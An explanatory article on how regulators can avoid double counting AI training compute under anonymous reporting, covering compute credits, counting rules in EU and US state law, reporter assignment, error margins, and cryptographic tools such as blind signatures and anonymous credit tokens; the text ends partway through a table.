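# Preventing double counting of AI compute in anonymous reporting

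## What double counting is and why anonymity makes it harder to catch

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform. Governments use the figure because it is a rough guide to how capable, and so how risky, a general-purpose model may be. Compute is also easier to observe than the other inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in big data centres, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to control.

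Double counting means wrongly entering the same compute more than once. A regulator who knows who filed each report can usually find duplicates by comparing names. Under anonymous reporting, the regulator would learn how much compute went into training but not which company used it, so there would be no names to compare.

### The sizes involved

In this invented example, one compute credit, a digital token that stands for a fixed amount of compute, is worth 10^20 FLOP. Developer A holds 1,500,000 credits, enough for 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A trains one model with 10^26 FLOP, a very large run, which requires 1,000,000 credits. It rents 100,000 chips for this run from a cloud provider, P. Developers B and C also report to the same regulator.

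Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the speed of an NVIDIA H100 chip at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Newer chips are faster, but this round number keeps the arithmetic simple. At that speed, 100,000 chips would get through one credit per second and finish A's run in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Chips rarely run at full speed during training. At an assumed 40% of peak, the run takes 29 days and about 69 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour).

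### Three kinds of double counting

A credit is a piece of data, and anyone can copy data. If A can present the same million credits for a second run of equal size, it will have done 2 × 10^26 FLOP with permission for 1.5 × 10^26, and it will still have 500,000 unused credits. This is double spending, and it causes actual use to exceed the cap. Trading makes this worse because A could also sell B a credit that A has already used.

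The example's credits for training FLOP borrow from two published proposals for such caps but match neither. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests tradable allowances for FLOP, but only for inference (running finished models for customers), arguing that a cap on development would harm research. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which states auction permits to build computing capacity, and companies then trade them.

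Another kind of double counting uses one declared training run to account for two sets of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre operator adds up the work it has declared and compares the sum with what its chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, there was no room for a secret training run. Suppose A has another 100,000 chips at a different site and secretly trains a model there for 29 days. A shows the record of its declared run to the inspectors at P's data centre, and shows the same record to the inspectors at the other site. The record appears to account for the chips at both sites, so some 69 million chip-hours of other work go unreported. The regulator's total is therefore too low, although the term "double counting" suggests it would be too high.

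A can get a similar result by exaggerating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) warns of "inflated compute use attacks", in which a developer declares real work but overstates how much compute it took. Even honest declarations can differ from the compute the chips performed, because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator who declares 10^25 FLOP for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector has to accept some gap of this kind, and a developer can hide other work in it.

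The remaining kind of double counting doesn't require dishonesty. Most AI development takes place on rented chips, according to Sastry and colleagues, who discuss reporting duties for both cloud providers and developers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that providers keep records of their customers' use and help verify what developers report. If A and P each report the same 10^26 FLOP, a regulator who adds the reports gets 2 × 10^26. The total is wrong even though nobody has broken a cap or hidden anything, and a treaty body might conclude that a country had exceeded its limit. Excusing P from reporting would fix the error but remove the second record against which to check A's.

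The same mistake can happen between chips within one run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes a tamper-resistant device to monitor each AI chip, gives an example. One chip does 2,000 FLOP and passes its result, with the count attached, to a second chip. The second chip does 1,000 FLOP more and sends the result back marked 3,000. If the first chip's device adds that 3,000 to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 FLOP when the chips did only 3,000. The paper proposes keeping a log with a separate entry for each source, under a session number, so that overlapping entries show up when two logs are combined.

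### How names expose a duplicate

In ordinary reporting, the company's name serves the same purpose as that session number. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an audit of cloud providers could work. The provider collects its allocation logs and billing records under each customer's unique identifier. It calculates the FLOP for each job by multiplying the chips' peak speed, the share of that speed in use, the active seconds and the number of chips. It then adds up each customer's jobs, checks the result against total billed chip-hours, and twice a year submits a list of customers and the FLOP each used.

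With such a list, the regulator can deal with all the cases above. A's account falls from 1,500,000 credits to 500,000 after the run, so an attempt to spend the first million again fails. If inspectors at two sites both receive a training record from A, they can compare the two. A's report names P as the host and P's report names A as the customer, so the regulator can enter the run once.

A comparison of customer names is only as reliable as the names themselves. Avellar and Grunewald expect that a customer trying to avoid a limit would spread its work over several providers, and they think providers would need a shared platform to notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that each provider's records cover only its own business and leave out companies that run their own chips. A customer can also use a shell company to appear under a second name, which can defeat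 the comparison without any cryptography.

Without names, the regulator has only a list of amounts. Suppose two entries each read 10^26 FLOP. If developer A and its compute provider P both reported the same run, the true total is 10^26. If developers A and B each trained a model of that size, the total is 2 × 10^26. The list is identical in both cases, so a rule that deletes matching amounts could remove B's run, and a rule that keeps every entry could count A's run twice. Real duplicates also won't always match, because P calculates from chip-hours and A may calculate from the arithmetic its model required.

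Credits and training records have the same problem. Without accounts, there is no balance to deduct spent credits from. If inspectors receive the same unnamed training record at two sites, they may not recognise it as the same one, because whatever hides A's identity will probably also hide the details of the run.

Anonymous checking is still possible. The regulator needs to recognise when the same credit or run appears more than once, and the company's name is just a convenient way to do that. The session numbers in the chip example prevent double counting without naming anyone.

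### Reporting today

Under the duties now in force in the European Union and California, reporters must identify themselves. The EU's AI Act requires a model's provider (the Act's word for its developer) to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The duty applies from 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

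California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these developers must publish transparency reports on their own websites and report serious safety incidents to a state office. Although the act uses a compute threshold to determine who must report, the reports are mostly about risk. An earlier US federal order, which a new order revoked in January 2025, required reports from developers and from owners of large computing clusters. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

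The newest proposals also name the reporting companies. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of all the chip-hours it uses, broken down by workload, as the basis for a public disclosure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that five include compute-use reporting.

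Researchers have published components that anonymous reporting could use, but as of early December 2026 no government, treaty body or company appears to have piloted it for AI compute. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists even the underlying task of verifying what a set of chips has been doing as unsolved.

### Anonymous towards whom?

A report can be anonymous to some readers and not to others. California already has a mild version of this in the summaries of catastrophic risks that large developers must send the state every three months. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes these filings as confidential, so the state knows who filed each summary but the public doesn't see it. The same arrangement for compute reports would satisfy a developer that wants to keep the size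 and timing of its next model out of the news.

Keeping compute use secret from rivals is harder. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's collected compute reports would give a detailed picture of who is ahead, and would be a "uniquely attractive target" for commercial and state spies. They add that a single employee who moves from the regulator to a competing firm could do damage. Heim and colleagues observe that many leading AI developers run large clouds themselves or have close ties to a company that does. If P trains its own models, it competes with A and can already see what A used from its billing records, which no reporting scheme can prevent.

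Some reporters may want to be anonymous to the regulator too. States that join a treaty may not want an international body, with staff from rival countries, to know which of their companies has the largest runs. A developer may fear that someone will break into the regulator's records, and so prefer that the regulator never hold its identity. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls the general difficulty the recursive oversight problem. An overseer who sees everything could also misuse the information, so somebody then has to watch the overseer.

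Privacy law gives this position limited support. *Compute Monitoring*, a note in a Harvard law journal, argues against forcing cloud providers to break their customers' encryption, but treats the reporting of objective figures such as processing power and training time as constitutionally acceptable.

If reports are anonymous only to the public and to rivals, the regulator can still compare names, remove duplicates and publish a total, though outsiders have to trust that total. If reports are also anonymous to the regulator, it can't compare names. Giving each reporter a permanent code number would restore this check, but it would also link all of a reporter's filings, so a slip that revealed who made one would reveal who made the rest. Very few companies can train a model with 10^26 FLOP, so the anonymity set, meaning all the parties who could have made a given report, is small even if no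 one makes a mistake.

### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the common SHA-256. The same data always give the same hash, but changing even one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Shavit proposes that firmware on AI chips should occasionally hash the part of the model held in the chip's memory. The developer would later have to produce a training record that accounts for that hash. A hash hides its input only if the input is hard to guess. Anyone who sees a hash of A's name can hash the name of every AI developer and find the one that matches.

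A digital signature shows who approved a piece of data and that nobody has altered it since. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone else can check it with the matching public key. The issuer, the body that creates credits, would sign each one so that P or the regulator could recognise a genuine credit. Signatures prevent forgery but not double spending, because a copy of a signed credit passes the same check as the original.

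A commitment locks in A's compute total without revealing it. A picks a long random number, hashes it together with the total, and hands over the hash. The random number keeps others from working out the total by guessing. A can later open the commitment by revealing both numbers, and it cannot switch to a different total because it could not find another input that produces the same hash. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a verification design posted on the forum LessWrong, uses commitments in this way. The verifier holds only signed hashes of the evidence and can later require the developer to enter a random part of the evidence into a secure environment for checking.

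If A hashes the same training record twice, the two hashes are equal, which reveals the repetition. If A instead commits to the record twice with fresh random numbers, the two commitments look unrelated, which protects privacy but also hides the reuse. Anonymous reporting needs a value that repeats whenever the same credit or run is submitted again, but that nobody can trace to its owner. For credits, this value is called a nullifier.

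A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Bluemke and colleagues use the example of a driving licence. A barman checking that a customer is old enough to drink sees the date of birth and other personal details on the card, whereas a cryptographic proof could confirm that the customer is old enough without revealing any of them. Similarly, A could prove that the total inside its commitment is below 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP without opening the commitment. The proof would not show that the total A committed to is correct.

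Proofs about a few numbers are quick to make, but Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an estimate that using existing methods to prove claims about an entire training run would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They propose that the developer publish commitments throughout the run and prove only randomly chosen pieces. They estimate the added cost to the developer at roughly 2% to 10%, and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

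A Merkle tree condenses a long list into a single hash. The list-keeper hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash, called the root, is left. To show that a credit is on the list, A supplies the credit and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root without needing to see any other credit. For a list of 1,500,000 credits, the path has 21 steps, so the neighbouring hashes total 672 bytes with SHA-256.

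An ordinary path of this kind reveals which credit A is using. A can hide that by putting the path inside a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows only that A knows some valid credit on the list, not whether A has already used that credit for another run.

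## Deciding what to count and who reports it

A regulator can count compute twice even when every credit is genuine and every report is true. Suppose developer A trains a base model, a general model meant for further training, with 10^26 FLOP. A then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on narrower data, to make one derivative for programming and another for medicine. Each takes another 10^25 FLOP. If the rules require developers to report all the compute used to produce each model, A correctly reports 1.1 × 10^26 for each derivative. The regulator adds the two reports and gets 2.2 × 10^26, but A used only 1.2 × 10^26.

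Cryptography can't catch this double counting. The derivatives are different models with different training records, so their hashes differ, and A hasn't used any credit twice. A zero-knowledge proof would only confirm that both figures are correct. The error comes from adding them, so the counting rules have to prevent it.

### A model ledger and a spending ledger

One remedy is to keep two ledgers. A model ledger lists all the compute behind each model. It is useful for assessing capability because a derivative keeps most of what its base model learned, so the base's 10^26 FLOP should be counted under every derivative. A usage ledger lists each computation once, however many models later benefit from it, and is needed for caps, credits and national totals. The official and industry rules described below all define compute per model, so the usage ledger would be an addition to them.

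The ledgers differ because adding up the model ledger counts a training run once for every reported model it contributed to. If run r used c(r) compute and contributed to k(r) reported models, the sum overstates the compute used by c(r) × (k(r) − 1). A's base run contributed to two reported derivatives, so the excess is 10^26. If A also reports the base model itself, k(r) is 3 and the sum reaches 3.2 × 10^26.

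Credits should be deducted according to the spending ledger. Of A's 1,500,000 credits, the base run uses 1,000,000 and the two derivatives use 100,000 each, which leaves 300,000. A regulator who used the model ledger instead would deduct 2,200,000 credits for the derivatives alone, because that ledger includes the base run in each derivative's total, and A would appear to have exceeded its cap.

An anonymous report can serve both ledgers if it has separate fields for new and inherited compute. For each derivative, A would enter 10^25 as new and 10^26 as inherited. The regulator adds only the new compute across reports to get the total compute used, and adds both fields in each report to check whether that model crosses a threshold. A dishonest developer could label new compute as inherited to keep it out of the total, so the regulator would need evidence that an earlier report covers the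 inherited amount. A visible reference to that report would provide this evidence, but it would also reveal that several reports share a base model.

Compute is harder to total for merged models, which developers can make by averaging the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of existing models. If A merges its two derivatives, adding their totals gives 2.2 × 10^26 for the merged model but counts the base twice within a single entry. Adding each contributing run once gives 1.2 × 10^26.

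How a merged model's compute is counted can decide whether it crosses a legal threshold. If a base model takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and two fine-tuned versions each add 10^24, adding the versions' totals gives the merged model 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP, above a threshold of 10^26. Counting each run once gives 6.2 × 10^25, which is also the better guide to capability. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that merging two independently trained models can add up their compute without a proportional gain in capability. They also report that some developers routinely merge parallel training branches.

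### The European Commission's counting rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on estimating training compute, which developers use to work out whether a model exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026. As of May 2026, the Commission's page for the guidelines had only the original July 2025 text.

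Developers must generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That covers pre-training (the long first stage on a large body of data), fine-tuning and producing some training data. A developer who merges models or starts from existing weights also counts the compute used to train those models or weights. The annex has no specific rule for merged models that share a base model.

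Synthetic data is training material that an AI model produced. If the data isn't publicly accessible, the developer counts the compute that generated it, including the compute for samples it threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the 10. The compute for publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, since a developer may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data.

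This rule produces another harmless duplicate in the model ledger. If A uses 10^25 FLOP to generate a private dataset and trains two models on it, both models' entries correctly include that 10^25 FLOP. The spending ledger should include it once, when A generates the data.

Developers may leave out several other uses of compute:

- tests and safety evaluations that don't improve the model;
- experiments that help only because researchers learn from them;
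- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers while it trains;
- the repetition of intermediate calculations to save memory;
- the training of the parent model in distillation.

Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of another, the parent. The last exclusion covers only the parent's own training. The compute the parent uses to generate private training data for the student still counts, under the rule on synthetic data. Suppose a parent took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private data, and the student then trains with 10^25 FLOP. The student's entry is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the parent's training counted, the entry would be 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP.

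All the excluded work still uses chips, so a spending ledger meant to show everything a developer's chips did must include it. Removing the duplicates from the model ledger isn't enough to produce such a ledger. A ledger limited to training can use the Commission's exclusions, but its total will be lower than the amount of compute the chips performed, and anyone comparing the two has to allow for the difference.

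The annex offers two ways to calculate compute. The hardware-based formula is

C = N · L · H · U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the average share of that speed in use. For A's base run, 100,000 × 2,500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 gives 10^26 FLOP.

The architecture-based formula, for large language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text, is

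C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here P is the number of parameters (essentially the weights) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model trains on. The 6 is approximate. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP.

Developers may use either formula, or another method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They round that figure to two significant digits, as in 2.3 × 10^25.

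### Why other counting rules give different totals

Disagreements over what to include used to matter less. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data, distillation and reasoning training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on stages after pre-training.

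An extreme example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. A rule that counted only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. Its *Issue Brief* agrees with the Commission that every operation counts equally, whatever the chip's numerical precision, and that repeated calculations don't count, because they don't make the model more capable.

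The Forum and the Commission differ over discarded work. The Forum leaves out any version or branch of a model that the developer abandons, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from it. The Commission also leaves out failed experiments, but it counts discarded synthetic samples because the developer needed them to make its selection. If a developer trains five branches and keeps the best, the Forum would count only that one. One could stretch the Commission's reasoning about samples to cover all five, but the annex is unclear on this point.

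Erben and colleagues would count the compute for everything that directly updates the final model's weights, and for any data or other input that depends on the model's state at the time. This includes AlphaGo Zero's games, which were tailored to the system at that stage of training, and a parent model's "soft labels", the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer during distillation. They would exclude synthetic data that could serve other models just as well, which they compare to a standard dataset. If ten models used a private dataset of this kind, the Commission would count its compute under each model, while Erben and colleagues would not count it at all. A ledger of total compute used should include it once, which neither method does.

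The allowances for small items also have different purposes. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, so that developers can skip minor parts of the calculation. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave operations out of detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20% of a model's compute, because estimates are uncertain by about that much. The 20% allowance is reasonable for a single model but risky for a total across models. Fine-tuning accounts for only 9% of the compute behind each of A's derivatives, so A could leave it out every time. After ten derivatives, the spending ledger would be missing 10^26 FLOP, as much as the base model used.

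The Forum also proposes that a developer report only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months, because assessing every variant would be expensive and the regulator would learn little from it. A would then file one report of 1.1 × 10^26 for its two derivatives, and the regulator would miss 10^25. If A released the second derivative in the next period instead, it would file again and the base model's compute would be counted twice. A ledger of compute use therefore has to include the new compute in every variant, even if the developer needs to describe only the best one.

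### How US states treat fine-tuning

Under California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer checking a model against the 10^26 threshold must count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification it makes to an earlier model. The statute doesn't mention synthetic data, recomputation or margins of error. It requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under it.

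The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same counting rule. An earlier version also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act dropped that provision. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

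Illinois has also adopted the rule, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The governor signed the act in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties don't begin until 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

All three states therefore use a model ledger, in which the base model's compute counts again under each derivative. Their rules are less clear when the derivative belongs to another developer. Suppose developer B, which has no ties to A, fine-tunes A's base model with 10^25 FLOP. The resulting model took a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but B supplied less than a tenth of that. California defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. It is unclear whether B has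 "used" A's compute.

A Senate amendment to the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, proposed assigning responsibility so that A would not be the developer of B's version, but B would be if it met the definition for that version. The engrossed text in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* lacks this clause, so it is safer to treat the clause as sample wording than as law.

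The EU treats B differently. As an indicative test, the Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be the new model's provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For A's base model, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. B used 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold, so it has nothing to notify. If B doesn't know A's figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP.

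This spares small firms from duties meant for large ones, but it would leave gaps in a record of total compute use. Ten companies could each add 3 × 10^25 FLOP to A's model without becoming providers. Together they would have used three times as much compute as A, and none of it would appear in a notification. A treaty that caps total compute would need a reporting threshold based on new compute, whatever model it went into.

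Work by the original developer raises the opposite problem. The Commission treats everything A does to its model after pre-training as part of that model's lifecycle, so A's two derivatives may count as one model in the EU but two in California.

### Choosing one reporter for each run

A large training run can involve a developer, a partner that shares the cost, a contractor that does the training and a cloud provider that owns the chips. The regulator can't ask anonymous reporters whether their reports describe the same run, so the rules have to specify before the run begins which party will report it.

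Existing law only partly settles who should report. In the EU, the provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. If company A hires a contractor to train a model and then sells the model, A is the provider. If a consortium commissions a model, the provider is usually the coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself. This definition is a poor fit for counting compute because it covers only models placed on the market, and a model that A never releases takes just as much compute to train.

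State laws in California and New York cover anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which could describe both the contractor, who trained it, and A, who started the project. Cloud providers are easier to classify because companies that only host models developed by others are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's act also defines a "person" to include joint ventures and groups acting in concert, so a partnership can count as a single developer.

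The following rules draw on these laws but go beyond them:

1. The party that orders a run and will control the resulting weights reports it. A contractor that trains on someone else's behalf doesn't.
2. If several partners will control the weights, they name one of them in their contract to report the whole run. If they fail to, the duty falls on the partner that pays for the most compute.
3. The cloud provider files a record of the chip-hours it supplied, marked as a host record. The regulator uses it to check the developer's report and never adds it to the total.
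4. A company that modifies another's model reports its own work as new compute and the rest as inherited.
5. Whoever generates private synthetic data reports that compute as new. Anyone who later trains on the data enters it as inherited.

Suppose A and B jointly train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on chips rented from cloud provider P. If all three report the run and the regulator adds the reports, the total is 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Under these rules, A reports 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, P files a host record and B reports nothing. B should still get a receipt for A's report, so it can show an auditor that the report covers B's share.

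The partners might prefer to report their shares separately, say 7 × 10^25 for A and 5 × 10^25 for B. The total would be right, but neither report would exceed 10^26, so the regulator would not learn that a model above the threshold exists.

Rule 3 provides a second record without creating a second entry. Erben and colleagues also see cloud providers as a way to verify what developers declare. They warn that it is unclear whether the AI Act gives legal authority to obtain the data, and that providers may resist to protect their customers' confidentiality. If P trains its own models, it files as a developer for those runs and as a host for the runs it hosts for others.

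### What a 30% margin does to matching

Partners will sometimes misread the rules and report the same run twice. Comparing reported amounts is already an unreliable way to find duplicates, and the EU's margin of error makes it nearly useless.

The Commission measures the 30% from the reported figure, so a report of R is acceptable if the true amount lies between 0.7R and 1.3R. For a run of exactly 10^26 FLOP, any report from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 is acceptable. If A reports at the top of this range and B at the bottom, their figures for the same run differ by a factor of 1.3/0.7, or about 1.86. To catch every duplicate of an entry reported as 10^26 FLOP, the regulator would have to flag everything from 5.4 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26.

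Many unrelated runs would fall inside that range. For example, 20 separate runs spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP form 190 pairs, about 48 of which would be close enough to look like duplicates. Deleting one report from each of those 48 pairs would remove much of the ledger.

Requiring an exact match doesn't help, because honest reports of the same run will often differ. Rounding to two digits also leaves only 180 possible values across that whole range, so one or two unrelated pairs among the same 20 runs would probably match exactly by chance.

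The choice of formula adds to the spread of estimates. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and architecture-based estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They recommend that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. For estimates of 1.0 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26, the mean is about 1.18 × 10^26. With both figures, a regulator can also compare A's hardware-based estimate with P's host record, which measures the same thing. Closer agreement makes a match more plausible, but two separate runs of the same length on the same number of chips would agree just as closely.

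Comparing totals is no better at finding duplicates. If ten honest reports add up to 10^27 FLOP, the true sum could be up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP higher or lower. A regulator could therefore miss up to three duplicate entries of 10^26 FLOP each, even if it knew exactly how much computation all the chips in the country had performed.

The margin would also let developers hand over too few credits in a credit scheme. If A could use the lowest acceptable estimate for its 10^26 FLOP run, it would hand over about 770,000 credits instead of 1,000,000, and the 230,000 it kept would cover two more derivatives. The Commission chose 30% partly because developers must often estimate compute before training ends. That allowance is sensible for deciding who has to notify. A credit scheme could accept such an estimate as a deposit, but should base the final charge on measured use after the run.

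## Issuing credits that can be spent only once

Under the counting rules above, A's base run uses 1,000,000 of its 1,500,000 credits. The issuer must collect those credits without learning that they are A's, and refuse them if anyone presents them again. In the simplest design, a single issuer signs every credit and keeps a list of spent credits. Banks ran electronic cash this way in the 1990s, and two Google researchers have since designed a version that suits large balances. Neither was made for AI compute, so the examples with A are adaptations.

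### Blind signatures and electronic cash

A bank that signs numbered electronic coins can recognise each coin when it comes back and work out which customer spent it. *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (Chaum, 1983) proposed a way to prevent this. The customer picks the coin's serial number, disguises it and asks the bank to sign the disguised number. The customer then removes the disguise, and the signature is still valid for the original number.

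Chaum, Fiat and Naor (1990), in *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, describe the steps for RSA, a common signature method. The bank publishes a large number n, which is the product of two secret primes. Its signature on a number m is a cube root of m modulo n, meaning a number whose cube leaves the remainder m when divided by n. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, but only someone who knows the primes can produce one. With a toy value of n = 55, a withdrawal goes as follows:

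1. A picks the serial number 12 and a random blinding factor, 2. It multiplies 12 by 2³ to get 96, which leaves 41 when divided by 55, and sends 41 to the bank.
2. The bank signs 41 by finding its cube root, 46. It sends 46 to A and charges A's account for one coin.
3. A divides 46 by its blinding factor and gets 23.
4. A spends the coin by showing the pair 12 and 23. Since 23³ is 12,167, which leaves 12 when divided by 55, the signature is valid.
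5. The bank looks for 12 on its list of spent coins. If 12 isn't there, the bank accepts the coin and adds it.

The bank sees 41 and 46 at the withdrawal, and 12 and 23 at the payment. It can't link the two pairs, because other coins fit the withdrawal equally well. For example, a coin with serial number 8 and signature 2 would also have produced 41 and 46 if the customer had used 23 as the blinding factor. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because the bank's data doesn't show which coin was withdrawn.

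In the toy version, anyone can forge a credit by picking a signature first, such as 2, and cubing it to get a matching serial number, 8. Real systems prevent this by having the bank sign a longer number built from the serial number by a fixed rule. A forger can't produce such a number by cubing a signature.

*Basic Security of the ecash Payment System* (Schoenmakers, 1997) describes a commercial version by the company DigiCash, which several banks were using at the time. Serial numbers were 160 random bits long, so two customers would practically never choose the same one. The bank needed to store only the 20-byte serial number of each spent coin.

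A bank that can't see what it is signing can't see the amount either, so DigiCash used a different type of signature for each denomination, with values that doubled from half a cent upwards. This works for shopping but is awkward for compute credits. If A held its 1,500,000 credits in the fewest possible coins of this kind, it would have one coin worth 1,048,576 credits and nine worth 451,424 in total, so it couldn't pay exactly 1,000,000. Chaum's *Online Cash Checks* describes an early scheme for giving change, in which a customer's change built up over several payments.

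### How Anonymous Credit Tokens work

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes a protocol that puts a user's whole balance into one token and replaces it with a new token each time the user spends credits. The protocol is meant for web services that sell prepaid requests or limit how many requests each user can make.

The issuer has a private key, x, and publishes the matching public key. Everyone uses the same five fixed public points on an elliptic curve, G, H1, H2, H3 and H4, which must have no known relation to one another. Anyone can add these points or multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to recover k from k·H2 on an ordinary computer.

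Issuing a token takes three steps:

1. A picks a random nullifier, k, and a random blinding number, r. It sends the issuer the commitment K = k·H2 + r·H3, with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the two numbers inside.
2. The issuer knows that it is dealing with A and decides that A should receive c = 1,500,000 credits. It also chooses a label, ctx, such as the year in which the credits are valid. It picks a random number e and computes the signature (G + c·H1 + ctx·H4 + K) / (e + x).
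3. The issuer sends A the signature and e, with a proof that it used its published key. Without this proof, the issuer could sign A's token with a special key and recognise the token later.

The issuer sets the amount and the label itself, so A can't inflate its balance. The nullifier stays hidden inside K.

To pay for its base run, A spends s = 1,000,000 credits:

1. A works out that it will have m = 500,000 credits left. It picks a new nullifier, k′, and a new blinding number, r′, and prepares the commitment K′ = m·H1 + k′·H2 + r′·H3.
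2. A sends the issuer the old nullifier k, the amount s, the label and K′ (in pieces, as explained below). It also sends a disguised copy of the signature and a zero-knowledge proof.
3. The issuer looks for k on its list of spent nullifiers and refuses the payment if it finds it. Otherwise it checks the proof and adds k to the list.
4. The issuer signs K′ in the same way as it signed K. A now has a token for 500,000 credits whose nullifier the issuer has never seen.

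The proof must show three things: A holds a genuine signature on a token containing k, the payment and the remainder add up to the balance in that token, and the remainder isn't negative. The third needs special care because the arithmetic wraps around, like the hours on a clock, at a number slightly above 2^252. If A tried to spend 1,600,000 credits, its remainder of −100,000 would wrap around to an enormous positive number.

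A rules this out by writing the remainder in binary with a fixed number of digits, L. It commits to each digit separately and proves that each digit is 0 or 1. With L = 32, the remainder must lie between 0 and 4,294,967,295. A's 500,000 fits in this range, but the wrapped-around number has more than 250 binary digits. The issuer multiplies each commitment by its digit's place value and combines the results to get K′. The same commitments are therefore used both to prove that A has enough credits and to request its change.

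If A later pays 100,000 credits for each of its two derivatives, the full history looks like this:

| Event | What the issuer sees | What A holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A's name, 1,500,000 credits, K | 1,500,000 credits, nullifier k |
| Base run | k, 1,000,000 credits spent | 500,000 credits, nullifier k′ |
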